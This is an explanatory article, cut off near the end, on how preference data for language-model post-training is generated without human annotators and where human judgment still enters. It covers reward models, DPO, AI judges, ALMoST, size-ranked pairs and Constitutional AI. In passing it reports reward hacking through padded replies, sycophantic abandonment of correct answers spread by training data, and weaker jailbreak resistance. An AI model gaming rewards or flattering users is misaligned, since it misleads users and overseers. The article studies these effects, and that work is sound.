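# What human signal remains when preference data is fully self-generated

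## What preference data is, and where people can enter a pipeline without annotators

Developers build a large language model in two stages. They first train it to predict the next word in a very large body of text, most of it written by people, which produces a base model. Everything afterwards, including training on demonstrations of good answers and on comparisons between answers, is post-training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates the difference by giving two models the opening of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then continues with scraps of web text. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, names him, gives his dates in office and stops.

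Much of post-training relies on preferences because for many requests nobody can write down the one right answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, one labeled better and the other worse. Paid annotators used to supply most of these labels. In an annotation-free pipeline, a model or a rule supplies them instead. It is then unclear where human judgment still affects the outcome, and whether its influence survives repeated rounds of training.

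### From a pair of answers to a trained model

Lambert gives an example of two replies to a user who is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. The blunt reply tells the user to practise, get some sleep and stop overthinking. The warm reply acknowledges the stress, then suggests one quick run-through and a focus on one or two main points. If an annotator marks the warm reply as better, the prompt, the two replies and the mark form a preference pair. The mark does not record how much better the warm reply was, or why.

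A reward model turns many such marks into scores. It reads a prompt and a reply and returns a number r, meant to predict how much people would like the reply. The usual link between scores and marks is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from statistics:

P(warm preferred to blunt) = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap)), where gap = r(warm) − r(blunt)

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the marks in the data as probable as possible, by minimising the negative logarithm of this probability. For the example pair, that loss is 0.31 if the warm reply leads by 1 and 1.31 if it trails by 1. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that adding the same constant to the score of every reply to a prompt changes no predicted preference, so a score has no absolute meaning. Zhao also warns against equating reward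 with human values.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model to follow instructions, collect preference pairs and fit a reward model to them. The language model then writes replies, and an algorithm raises the probability of those that the reward model scores highly. Too much of this optimization produces reward hacking, where the measured reward rises without the quality it was meant to measure. Zhao gives the example of annotators who often prefer detailed answers to terse ones. The reward model learns to treat length as a sign of quality, and the language model ends up padding its replies.

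To limit this, RLHF subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Write p₀ for the starting model's probabilities and p for the new model's. Training then maximises

average r(reply) − β × KL(p ‖ p₀)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(p/p₀) over the new model's replies, and β sets the price of moving. The problem has an exact solution:

p(reply) = p₀(reply) × exp(r(reply)/β) / Z

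with Z a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the starting model gives only our two replies, the warm one 20% of the time, and the warm reply leads by 1. With β = 1 its share rises to 40%, and with β = 0.25 to 93%. But p₀ multiplies everything. A reply that the starting model produced once in a million tries would, with the same lead and β = 0.25, still appear only about once in 18,000. Even with human labels, then, the result depends heavily on what the model was already inclined to write.

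Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same target without a separate reward model. Solving the equation above for the reward gives r = β log(p/p₀) + β log Z. Since Z is the same for both replies to a prompt, it cancels from the gap, and the language model's own probabilities can stand in for the scores in the Bradley–Terry formula. The loss on the example pair becomes

−log σ( β log[p(warm)/p₀(warm)] − β log[p(blunt)/p₀(blunt)] ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t))

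At the start, p equals p₀, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. Training lowers the loss by raising the probability of the warm reply relative to the blunt one.

None of this mathematics requires the mark to come from a person. Developers can instead use an AI judge, a language model that scores or compares answers according to written instructions and criteria called the judge prompt. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (Ji, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) lists three known biases of AI judges, which favour answers in certain positions, longer answers and answers they wrote themselves. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while synthetic data has low noise and high bias. This matters for training because random errors tend to cancel out over many pairs, but a consistent bias does not.

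### What "self-generated" replaces

*CREAM* (Wang, He et al., 2024) expresses iterative preference training as one formula containing a labelling function z, which takes a prompt and two replies and returns 1 or 0 to show which reply is preferred. In RLHF, a person provides this label. With AI feedback, it comes from an outside model such as GPT-4. In a self-rewarding loop, where a model grades its own answers and trains on the grades, it comes from the model being trained. The rest of the formula stays the same: the prompts, any demonstrations, the starting model inside the DPO loss, and the two replies, which the language model writes in ordinary RLHF too.

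For small models that cannot follow a judge prompt well, Wang and colleagues instead compare log(p/p₀) for the two replies and prefer the one whose probability has risen more relative to the reference model. If the current model and the reference are identical, both values are zero and the rule gives no preference between the warm reply and the blunt one. The label can only reflect how earlier training changed the model. If that training used human demonstrations, they still influence the label.

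Some pipelines automate more than labeling. Ji and colleagues split synthetic data into instructions, responses and feedback, and a model can generate all three. Even then, the process often starts from seed data, a small set of examples that people wrote or ranked.

### Seven entry points

An entry point is a place where a human choice or human-made data affects which answer the pipeline prefers. In pipeline order there are seven:

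1. The base model's human text. It contains a great many people giving comfort and advice, so a leaning towards one reply can exist before any post-training.
2. The prompts. Somebody writes or selects them, or supplies the seed data for generating more. A collection with no anxious users yields no pairs about how to treat one.
3. The instructions or examples given to the answering model. If developers ask for a supportive tone in one reply and not in the other, they have largely settled how the two will differ.
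4. The ranking rule or judge prompt. "Prefer the more empathetic answer" and "prefer the more concise answer" can rank the same two replies in opposite orders.
5. The filters. Developers discard pairs that look too close, too long or malformed, and so decide which comparisons count.
6. The choice of checkpoint and stopping time. Training produces a series of saved versions, and somebody picks one.
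7. The final evaluation. It affects preferences when developers act on the result, by keeping a method, dropping it or changing it.

The base model has a measurable influence even when human labels are present. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and some on Meta's Llama. It tested each model on 54 value-laden prompts and ranked single-word responses by score. On positively framed prompts, the Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement higher than the Gemma-based models did, and words about relationships lower. One comparison used two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same preference data, one on each base. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the Gemma-based model scored variants of "Love" highest,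 while the Llama-based model scored variants of "Freedom" highest.

Christian and colleagues found the same split in the word probabilities of the underlying pretrained models. They then trained reward models using the same data and settings for each base model, and the difference persisted. The effect is medium-sized and concerns one-word answers, which are fairly different from a reply to a nervous speaker. Comparing two model families also can't separate the effect of the text each developer collected from the effects of its other design choices. Still, the leaning persisted despite training on explicit preference labels, and a pipeline without human labels has less to counteract it.

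The judge prompt is the most visible entry point, but the evidence suggests that the people who write it control less than they might think. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 AI judges on 880 items, using two instructions with the same meaning but different wording. Each judge saw each instruction twice, so the researchers could subtract the judge's disagreement with itself. Rewording still reduced agreement on all four tasks, and on two of them the reduction exceeded the threshold the researchers had set for a practical effect. The reduction was about three times as large when judges gave a rating from one to five as when they made a choice. In a much smaller test, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that switching to an equivalent prompt changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases.

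Changing the meaning of a grading criterion may change an LLM judge's verdicts too little. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) kept 1,000 health conversations and their answers fixed and reversed the criterion, so every verdict should have flipped. Only 16.8% did in the pairs with Gemma, and 32.2% in those with Llama. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, and some may have been faulty despite a manual check, but faulty reversals would have to be very common to explain figures this low. When a verdict doesn't depend on the written criterion, its most likely source is the judge's own training.

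### The information argument

A general result limits what all seven entry points can deliver together. Let H be what people prefer, S everything the pipeline starts from (base model, prompts, judge prompt, rules, filters) and D the data it generates. Mutual information, written I(H;S), is the number of bits by which knowing S reduces uncertainty about H. Suppose the pipeline computes D from S plus chance, and the chance part, such as random sampling, has no link to H. Then D holds nothing about H that S lacks, or I(H;D | S) = 0. The chain rule of information theory splits the joint information in two ways:

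I(H;S) + I(H;D | S) = I(H;D) + I(H;S | D)

The second term on the left is zero and the last term on the right cannot be negative. Therefore

I(H;D) ≤ I(H;S)

This is the data processing inequality. Suppose people are, as far as anyone knows, equally likely to prefer warm or blunt replies, so H is one bit, and S amounts to a guess that is right 80% of the time, which provides 0.28 bits about H. If a judge reports the guess faithfully nine times in ten, one label provides 0.17 bits. Averaging a million labels recovers the guess almost perfectly, so together they approach 0.28 bits but never exceed it. If the guess is wrong, the average favors the wrong reply.

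Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, extend the argument to repeated rounds. When each model learns only from its predecessor's outputs, information about the target can stay level or fall, never rise. An outside signal E loosens the bound:

I(H; next model) ≤ I(H; current model) + I(H; E | current model)

A fixed set of written criteria can serve as E. It can restore information lost in an earlier round, but if people wrote the criteria before the start, they are already part of S and cannot raise the total above I(H;S). Li and colleagues repeatedly trained a judge on its own past verdicts while it inferred the grading criteria from context. Although the answers under review stayed the same, the judge accepted fewer in every iteration, until it rejected nearly all of them. They interpret this as an effect of the inequality. That seems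 too strong, because the inequality rules out a gain in information but does not predict that a judge will grow harsher, or how fast.

The data processing inequality also does not measure how usable information is. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, compare an encrypted message with its plain text. Both hold the same information in the classical sense, because an observer with unlimited computing power could recover one from the other. A real reader can use only the plain text, so decryption creates usable information. *Data Checklist* (2024) reconciles this with the inequality by explaining that processing adds no new information but makes existing information easier to use. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, likewise treat the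 inequality as an upper limit that does not determine how much of the available information a given procedure can reach.

A base model may have learned from its training text that anxious people welcome a kind word, yet rarely write one itself. A judge prompt can elicit this knowledge, and training can make kind replies the default, with no new human input. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) describes a more dramatic case, in which AlphaZero reached superhuman strength from the rules alone, without human games. The analogy is limited because the rules of a game determine who has won, so AlphaZero had its full target from the start, while no such rule determines which reply a nervous speaker should get.

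The bound also fails once a person looks at results and changes the pipeline. The generated data then depends on both S and that person's reaction, which carries new information about H. Choosing one of three checkpoints after reading their answers can add as much as log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, which is more than enough to settle the one-bit question above. A developer who reads a batch of replies, finds them cloying and edits the judge prompt has in effect annotated the data without labelling any pairs.

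### Three meanings of drift

Drift is a growing gap, over successive rounds, between what the training signal rewards and what people prefer or have specified. Researchers use the word for three different observations. The first is that the model's choices on fresh pairs match human raters' choices less often than before. The second is that answers grow more alike and unusual ones disappear. The extreme form of this is model collapse, which can follow repeated training on model outputs. The third is that answers comply less often with the principles people wrote at the start.

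A model can drift in one of these ways without drifting in the others. One that sends every nervous speaker the same warm paragraph may please raters and follow a principle about empathy while its responses lose all variety. Another may follow the principle so rigidly that raters tire of it. A result on one kind of drift is therefore weak evidence about the other two.

Every study measures a proxy for human values rather than H itself: votes from a particular group of raters, verdicts from an AI judge, a benchmark score or compliance with a text. Zhao notes that raters differ by culture and expertise, and that a majority label can hide serious harm to a minority. In the human comparisons that Bellibatlu and colleagues used, annotators chose the longer answer about 70% of the time, and we can't tell from the votes alone how often the extra length made the answer better.

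## Ranking answers by a rule of thumb: the ALMoST experiment

In 2023, most openly available assistants learned either from human demonstrations or from the output of a commercial model that annotators had helped to shape. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback*, tried to do without both. They ranked answers by origin, preferring an answer from a larger model with a better prompt to one from a smaller model with a worse prompt. The resulting model, ALMoST, has tiny components by current standards, but it is the clearest early case of a ranking rule replacing labels, and Kim and colleagues tested several of its components separately.

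### From a rule to a trained model

The starting point was Meta's LLaMA base models. To make them answer like an assistant, Kim and colleagues placed a few example conversations before each question, and the model continued in the same manner. Five configurations answered every question. The developers fixed their order in advance, from best to worst:

1. the 30-billion-parameter (30B) model with three "Faithful" examples
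2. the 30B model with five "HHH" examples
3. the 13B model with three HHH examples
4. the 7B model with three HHH examples
5. the 7B model with one HHH example

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) wrote the HHH prompt, 14 conversations in which an assistant is helpful, honest and harmless, for *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. Kim and colleagues also took from that study the observation that people tend to prefer answers from larger models and longer prompts. Their rule is that larger models beat smaller ones, more examples beat fewer, and better examples beat worse ones. These criteria can conflict. The second configuration has more examples than the first, but the developers considered the first configuration's examples better, so they had to decide whether number or quality mattered more.

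The 30B model generated about 10,000 questions from 10 that the researchers wrote. Five answers to each question make ten possible pairs, or roughly 100,000 pairs in all. Many would have the wrong label, because a large model sometimes gives a poor answer by chance. In one example, a user asks what the assistant can say about the moon. The 13B model's reply is a question about what the user would like to know, while the 7B model's reply gives some facts. The rule ranks the 13B model's reply higher.

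Two filters remove such cases. The first drops answers that contain or begin with certain phrases, such as "I don't know" or "well". It also checks length. Let M be the mean length of the answers to a question, in characters, and S their standard deviation. A pair survives only if

length(preferred) > length(rejected), or length(preferred) > M − S/2

When the mean length is 400 characters and the standard deviation is 200, a preferred answer of 320 characters can beat a longer one, but an answer of 250 characters can only beat a shorter one. This filter removes the moon example without requiring the longer answer to win every time. For the second filter, Kim and colleagues trained a separate reward model on 20,000 pairs of answers from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and kept only the pairs that it ranked the same way as the rule.

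The main reward model was trained on the 13,687 surviving pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. The 30B model then played both sides of simulated conversations, using the Faithful prompt as the assistant and another prompt as the user. The assistant generated four candidate replies for each turn, and the reward model selected one. A 7B model learned to imitate the resulting 19,752 demonstrations. Finally, reinforcement learning raised the 7B model's reward, with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model.

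### What the count of 18 annotations leaves out

Kim and colleagues count 18 human annotations, made up of 10 seed questions and 8 demonstrations (presumably the five HHH and three Faithful conversations). That is a fair count of the written examples but a poor measure of how much human judgment the pipeline contains.

The researchers made the Faithful prompt by revising HHH conversations by hand. In one original conversation, someone asks whether it is important to add salt when making spaghetti, and the assistant asks whether they mean adding it to the water. In the revised version, the assistant says yes and gives a numbered list of reasons. This change reflects a person's view of what a good answer looks like, and the ranking rule then placed answers in that style above all others.

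The filters contain similar choices. Kim and colleagues chose the length condition after finding that better responses were usually longer, which required some prior judgment of which responses were better. The StackExchange filter relies on human preferences more directly. According to *StackExchange Paired*, the description of the public dataset they used, each pair consists of two answers, one rated higher than the other. The researchers used more of these human-ranked pairs to build the filter than the whole pipeline produced for its main reward model. ALMoST still counts as annotation-free, although people's votes helped decide which pairs were kept.

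### Where the signal came from

To test the rule, Kim and colleagues compared individual configurations with Alpaca-7B, a LLaMA model trained on outputs from OpenAI's InstructGPT. GPT-4 judged answers to 80 questions twice, with the order reversed the second time, for 160 verdicts per configuration. With five HHH examples, increasing the model size from 7B to 30B raised the number of wins from 15 to 39. Going from one example to five raised the 7B model's wins only from 12 to 15.

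The wording of the examples mattered most. With three Faithful examples in place of three HHH ones, the same 7B model went from 12 wins to 52, ahead of the 30B model, which is about four times as large and used the standard prompt. Some of this gain may reflect GPT-4's bias toward longer answers, which the Faithful prompt encourages.

A second test measured how often reward models agreed with people. It used pairs from an Anthropic dataset in which annotators had marked the more helpful answer.

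| Source of the preference | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|
| Chance | 50.0% |
| Synthetic pairs, without the keyword and length filter | 55.5% |
| Always choose the longer answer | 59.4% |
| Synthetic pairs, without the StackExchange filter | 63.3% |
| StackExchange votes alone | 63.7% |
| Synthetic pairs with both filters | 65.2% |
| Full human-labeled training set | 71.8% |

Kim and colleagues describe 65.2% as 90% of the performance available from human data. That comparison is generous because guessing already scores 50%. The synthetic pairs provide about 70% of the gain over chance that human labels provide, and a little under half of the gain over always choosing the longer answer.

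The ranking rule scored only 55.5%, worse than simply measuring length, until the hand-made filter cleaned up its output. It is unclear whether the 55.5% run kept the StackExchange filter, but the comparison holds either way. StackExchange votes alone did almost as well as the whole synthetic pipeline. The rule with the hand-made filter reached 63.3% without those votes, and combining everything added only about two points, so the two sources probably overlap a great deal. Both may largely reward full, direct answers.

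The demonstrations also depend on the prompt. A model trained on simulated conversations with the HHH prompt beat Alpaca in 15.0% of GPT-4's comparisons. Switching to the Faithful prompt raised this to 40.0%, and letting the reward model choose among candidate replies brought a smaller gain, to 54.3%.

Human judges also preferred the final model to Alpaca and Dolly-v2, but not to Vicuna. For each comparison, three paid workers judged answers to the 80 questions, with instructions not to mistake length for quality. The model won 55.0% of comparisons with Alpaca. Against Dolly-v2, which had learned from human-written demonstrations, it won 58.8% (58.5% in the paper's abstract). Against Vicuna, which had learned from conversations with ChatGPT, it won 25%, tied 25% and lost the rest. The workers agreed moderately with one another and 80 questions is a small sample, so the lead over Alpaca is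 tentative. The results support the narrower claim that the pipeline could produce a competitive assistant for its time.

### When a stronger configuration is not a better guide to values

The ranking rule treats quality as one scale, so it can work for helpfulness, where larger models generally have an advantage, while giving little guidance on harmlessness. The category scores suggest that the synthetic training did much less for harmlessness than for helpfulness. On a benchmark that asks models to choose the better of two answers, the final ALMoST model scored 81.4% on helpfulness, ahead of Vicuna-7B at 79.7%. On harmlessness it scored 60.3%, compared with 72.4% for Vicuna and 50% for random guessing. It still beat Alpaca, which scored 53.4%, so the synthetic training did not obviously make the model more harmful.

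Reinforcement learning lowered the honesty score from 65.6% to 62.3%, a difference of about two questions on this small benchmark. Kim and colleagues explain that the honesty category concerns expressing uncertainty and that their filter had removed answers containing "I don't know", but nobody tested whether this caused the decline. Their example shows how the rule can go wrong. Asked about languages in South America, the 30B model with the HHH prompt says it doesn't know offhand, and the filter discards the reply. The same model with the Faithful prompt names Spanish, then adds 17.7 million speakers to 410 million and gets 537 million. The rule ranks this reply above the 7B model's answer, which is just "Spanish."

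### Ranking by size in 2025 and 2026

Developers still use the idea, now usually without a separate reward model. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) gave it a new justification in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, arguing that a model can learn from the difference between two answers even when both are worse than what it already writes. In a deliberately simple test, they used DPO to train a model to prefer answers with three bold headings over answers with two. The model's average rose from 5.9 headings per answer to 81.1, because DPO pushed it in the direction of the difference, far past the number of headings in either example.

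They then applied this to an 8B model, always preferring an answer from Qwen 2.5 3B to one from its 1.5B sibling. The model's average over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. The original data, for which GPT-4o had judged answers from much larger models, raised it to 63.0. GPT-4o preferred the 3B model's answer to the 1.5B model's 80.5% of the time. In a separate experiment, swapping the preferred and rejected answers turned a small gain into a loss. But preferring a 72B model's answers to those of a 32B or 14B model made the trained model worse.

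*Olmo 3* (2025) describes using this method in the preference training of a major open model. The preferred answers came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected ones from Qwen3 0.6B. For the version that follows everyday instructions, the developers added pairs ranked by an AI judge and found that the two kinds of data complemented each other.

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Decomposing the Delta* that ranking answers by model strength also improves reasoning models, with larger gains on science and coding questions when the gap in strength is wider. But they also improved mathematics scores by training on pairs that ranked a wrong final answer above a right one, so a higher benchmark score is weak evidence that the labels were correct.

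Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, checked labels that prefer the larger model's response against known answers. In most pairs both responses were right or both were wrong, so the labels could be checked on only 17.6% to 23.6% of pairs. In those pairs, the label was correct about two-thirds of the time on reasoning tasks and 84.5% to 89.1% of the time on search tasks. For one family of search models, preferring the larger model's responses lowered the trained model's score.

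As with AI judges, consistent bias is a bigger problem than random error. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, give a formula for the problem. Take any feature of an answer, such as a bulleted list, that the larger model produces with probability p₁ and the smaller one with probability p₂. If the two models answer independently, someone who sees only this feature can guess the label with accuracy

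1/2 + |p₁ − p₂| / 2

If the larger model uses lists in 80% of answers and the smaller one in 30%, the presence of a list is enough to guess the label correctly 75% of the time, and collecting more pairs does not change this. Qwen3 4B wrote the longer answer in 82% of its pairs with Qwen3 0.6B. Training on answers from a single pair of models consistently gave worse results than training on judged answers from many models. For one small model, the judged data raised the average score by 4.8 points, while single-pair data left it roughly unchanged. Using nine models without a judge recovered part of the difference for most of the models tested. These results are less favorable than those of Geng and colleagues, but the two teams trained mostly different models on different pairs, so it is hard to say which result is more typical.

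The same reasoning applies to traits that matter more than formatting. Geng and colleagues found that their best recipe cut average resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) from 90.1 to 74.7. They suspect this happened because Qwen 2.5 3B is easier to jailbreak than the 1.5B model. That can only be part of the explanation, because resistance also fell, to 82.0, when the preferred answers came from a Llama model that was harder to jailbreak than the smaller Llama model.

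Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. Preference training raised this rate from 12% to 32% for Olmo 3 7B. The preferred answers in Olmo's size-ranked pairs come from Qwen3 32B, which abandons correct answers 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B. Training on these pairs alone produced a rate of 35%, while training on them with the labels swapped produced a rate of 0.6%. Pairs ranked by an AI judge raised the rate much less.

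A person checking the data would probably have missed this. Blank and colleagues found no examples of a model giving in to a mistaken objection, and removing up to 60,000 of the most suspicious pairs did not fix the problem. The trait appears to be spread thinly across the whole dataset. Humans chose to rank the larger model's answers higher, but that rule favors everything that distinguishes those answers, including tendencies the developers never considered.

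### Human inputs in ALMoST

| Entry point | What people supplied | Evidence of its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Human-written text behind LLaMA | No separate test |
| Prompts | 10 seed questions and rules for discarding generated ones | No separate test |
| Examples for the answering model | HHH and Faithful conversations | Faithful examples raised the 7B model's wins from 12 to 52 out of 160 |
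| Ranking rule | An assumed order, drawn from earlier studies of human preferences | 55.5% agreement with human labels without the keyword and length filter |
| Keyword and length filter | Banned phrases and a length condition | About 10 points of agreement |
| StackExchange filter | 20,000 pairs ranked by votes | About 2 points of agreement; 63.7% when used alone |
| Checkpoint and stopping time | Choice of training length | No separate test |
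| Final evaluation | 12 paid workers | 55.0% wins against Alpaca, 58.8% against Dolly-v2 |

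## Written principles and contrasting prompts: Constitutional AI and its relatives

ALMoST's rule ranked answers by which model wrote them, regardless of content. A more direct approach is to describe a good answer in words and have a language model apply the description. Anthropic's Constitutional AI does this with a list of principles called a constitution. Related methods use principles to write better answers in the first place, or give a model opposite instructions so that it writes one good answer and one bad one. The human contribution to each of these pipelines includes more than the short written text, because the model learned to interpret that text from a great deal of other human data.

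### From a principle to a preference label

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train an assistant to decline harmful requests and explain why, without anyone labeling harmful answers. They started from a model trained with RLHF only to be helpful, so it also helped with harmful requests.

In the first stage, the model criticizes and rewrites its own answers. In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi, and the model recommends an app. It then follows a prewritten instruction to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in that reply, and writes that hacking invades the neighbor's privacy. Following another instruction, it rewrites the reply to advise against hacking. The researchers did this four times per prompt, drawing one of 16 principles at random each time, and fine-tuned a base model on the revisions.

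In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each prompt, and an AI judge compares them. The judge, usually a base model, receives the conversation, the answers marked A and B, and one principle drawn at random from a separate list of 16. One principle is to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say." The label is the judge's probabilities for the letters A and B, rescaled to sum to 1. If the judge gives A 0.6 and B 0.2, the training target is a 75% preference for A. A reward model learns from these targets, and reinforcement learning proceeds as in RLHF.

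People had written 42,496 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, and a base model generated another 140,335 in the same style. The AI judge replaced human annotators only for harmlessness. The researchers trained the reward model on 182,831 harmlessness comparisons from the judge and 135,296 helpfulness comparisons from annotators, so people supplied about 43% of its labels.

The researchers wrote both lists of principles themselves, in "a fairly ad hoc and iterative way." After too much training, the model began including phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in most of its replies to hostile prompts. The researchers applied new human judgment by rewriting some principles to discourage overreaction, and the answers seemed to improve.

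Constitutional AI also adjusted the strength of the labels. When the judge reasoned step by step before choosing, its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and training on them produced extreme answers. Limiting the targets to between 40% and 60% worked better. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 60% preference corresponds to a score gap of only 0.41, so this limit, which the constitution doesn't mention, restricted the influence of every principle. The judge in this version was the helpful assistant, so the human preference labels used to train it also affected how it applied the principles.

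Crowdworkers judged the final Constitutional AI model more harmless than one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The comparison probably favors Constitutional AI, because these workers had instructions to prefer thoughtful answers to evasive ones. The human harmlessness labels came from earlier workers, who had no such instruction and probably rewarded evasion. Some of the advantage may therefore come from a revised idea of a good answer, which new human labels could also have captured.

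### Principles without preference pairs: Dromedary

Constitutional AI requires a helpful assistant to start from. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision*, tried to start from only a base model, Meta's LLaMA-65B. They reported using fewer than 300 lines of human annotation to build their assistant, Dromedary, including 195 seed prompts, 16 principles and five worked examples.

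The base model first generates new questions from the seed prompts. For each question, it receives the principles and worked examples, writes a short note on which principles apply, and then answers. In one worked example, the question is who is president of the United States in 2025. The note cites the principles on helpfulness, candor and dated knowledge, and the answer explains that the model's knowledge ends in 2021. The researchers then fine-tune the base model on the questions and answers, without the principles and notes, so that it answers this way by default.

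Dromedary's training never ranks two answers, so it produces no preference pairs, but it shows what principles and examples can draw out of a base model without human preference labels. On a test of choosing the better of two answers, its harmlessness score rose from 71% to 91%. Honesty rose only from 72% to 74%, even though several principles concern candor and the limits of the model's knowledge. Sun and colleagues left tests of adding or removing principles for future work, so it is unclear which of the 16 made a difference, or whether the worked examples accounted for most of the improvement.

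As with ALMoST's 18 annotations, the line count leaves out some of the human judgment involved. The researchers drew on the principles of Constitutional AI and Microsoft's Bing chatbot, and on published findings about which prompts improve a model's performance. When early versions gave answers that were too short, or recited Wikipedia without addressing the question, they wrote another prompt asking for detailed answers and trained the model on the resulting answers. This improved its long answers but lowered its overall score on the two-answer test from 85% to 83%.

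### Opposite prompts: RLCD and DLMA

A model that can't reliably judge which of two answers is better may still be able to write a good one and a bad one on request. Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) used this ability in *RLCD* to build preference pairs. They gave a LLaMA base model the same conversation twice, each time with a short description of the next reply in parentheses, for example as harmless in one prompt and harmful in the other. They automatically labeled the reply to the positive prompt as the better one.

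This is close to ALMoST's method, since the label depends on how an answer was produced. But here both answers come from the same model, and the two prompts are as similar as possible apart from the quality in question. That should prevent some of the accidental differences that come with using a larger model. Yang and colleagues wrote one pair of phrases for helpfulness, three for story outlines and 16 for harmlessness, with the harmlessness pairs based on the comparison principles in Constitutional AI. The conversations came from existing collections of about 40,000 prompts per task.

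The researchers compared the contrasting-prompt method with having an AI judge rank two answers to an ordinary prompt. When a 7B model produced the training data, human raters preferred the contrasting-prompt method for helpfulness, giving it an average of 5.88 against 3.12. With a 30B model, the averages were 4.51 and 4.49. The researchers also tried keeping the contrasting answers but having the model relabel them. GPT-4 preferred the original method over relabeling in 86.0% of harmlessness comparisons at 7B, but only 54.6% at 30B. For story outlines at 30B, it preferred relabeling 63.6% of the time. The smaller model was much better at following an instruction to be harmful or harmless than at recognizing the difference afterwards.

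Automatic labels still fail when the model writes a bad answer to the good prompt. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation*, therefore used the prompts a second time, to score the answers. Their method, DLMA, takes an answer a₁ from the good prompt and an answer a₂ from the bad prompt to the same question q, and calculates

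R = log[p(a₁ | good, q) / p(a₁ | bad, q)] − log[p(a₂ | good, q) / p(a₂ | bad, q)]

Each term measures how much more probable the model finds an answer under the good prompt than under the bad one. Return to the wifi question, and suppose a₁ advises against hacking while a₂ names an app. The log-probabilities of a₁ are −40 under the good prompt and −52 under the bad one, and those of a₂ are −45 and −38. Then

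R = (−40 + 52) − (−45 + 38) = 12 + 7 = 19

The positive score supports the original label. A long or unusual answer has a low probability under both prompts, so the effects of its length and style mostly cancel out.

A negative score suggests that the label is wrong. In one example from Liu and colleagues, someone asks for the easiest way to make a person cry. With the good prompt, the model suggests saying that you never loved them, while with the bad prompt it suggests cutting onions, and the score is −6.0.

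DLMA adds the score to the DPO loss as a target for the gap between the two answers:

−log σ(β × gap − 0.2 × R)

Here the gap is the difference between log(p/p₀) for a₁ and for a₂, and R is limited to the range −40 to 40. At the start of training the gap is zero, and the push towards a₁ has strength σ(0.2 × R). This is 0.98 for the wifi pair and 0.23 for the onion pair, compared with 0.5 in ordinary DPO. The loss therefore reduces the effect of a doubtful label but doesn't reverse it, so the model still learns to prefer the cruel answer in the onion pair.

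People agreed with the sign of the score on 79.4% of pairs generated by the 7B model. When Liu and colleagues asked the same model which answer was better, agreement was 56.8%. On answers from an existing dataset, the score agreed with people only 51.0% of the time. They suggest that answers from other sources differ in too many ways besides harmlessness for the two prompts to isolate it. Most scores on contrasting pairs were positive, so always preferring the answer generated with the good prompt would usually give the same label. Some of the 79.4% agreement therefore probably reflects how the pairs were generated.

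The ablations also suggest that the contrasting prompts matter more than the score. In GPT-4's comparisons, the full method beat a version that used the same prompt for both answers by 53% to 24%, but beat a version without the score by only 30% to 17%, with the rest tied. Although DLMA uses no preference annotation, it also beat DPO on human labels from the same dataset by 45% to 34%. However, the Llama 2 models had first learned to follow instructions from the Alpaca dataset, which an OpenAI model generated, so the human feedback used to train that model had influenced them before DLMA began.

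### How much the wording decides

The same principles can produce different labels depending on the judge. As a baseline, Yang and colleagues gave LLaMA the comparison principles from Constitutional AI and trained reward models on its judgments. With a 7B judge, the reward model agreed with human harmlessness labels 35.6% of the time, worse than guessing. With a 30B judge, agreement rose to 45.7%. Bai and colleagues had used these principles successfully with a 52B model. They also gave the model example judgments, which Yang and colleagues left out, so size may not explain the whole difference. The principles alone did not give the weaker judges enough information to apply them correctly.

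Bai and colleagues varied the number of principles used for critique and revision and found no significant effect on harmlessness, as scored by a reward model trained on human labels. They did find that using more principles made the revised answers more diverse.

Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, tested more cleanly how a constitution's content affects a reward model. They wanted the reward model to give lower scores to statements expressing any of five traits, such as a desire for power or self-preservation. One version used four principles written for each trait, and another used nine general principles about what is best for humanity. The prompts, answers and judge stayed the same, so only the constitution differed.

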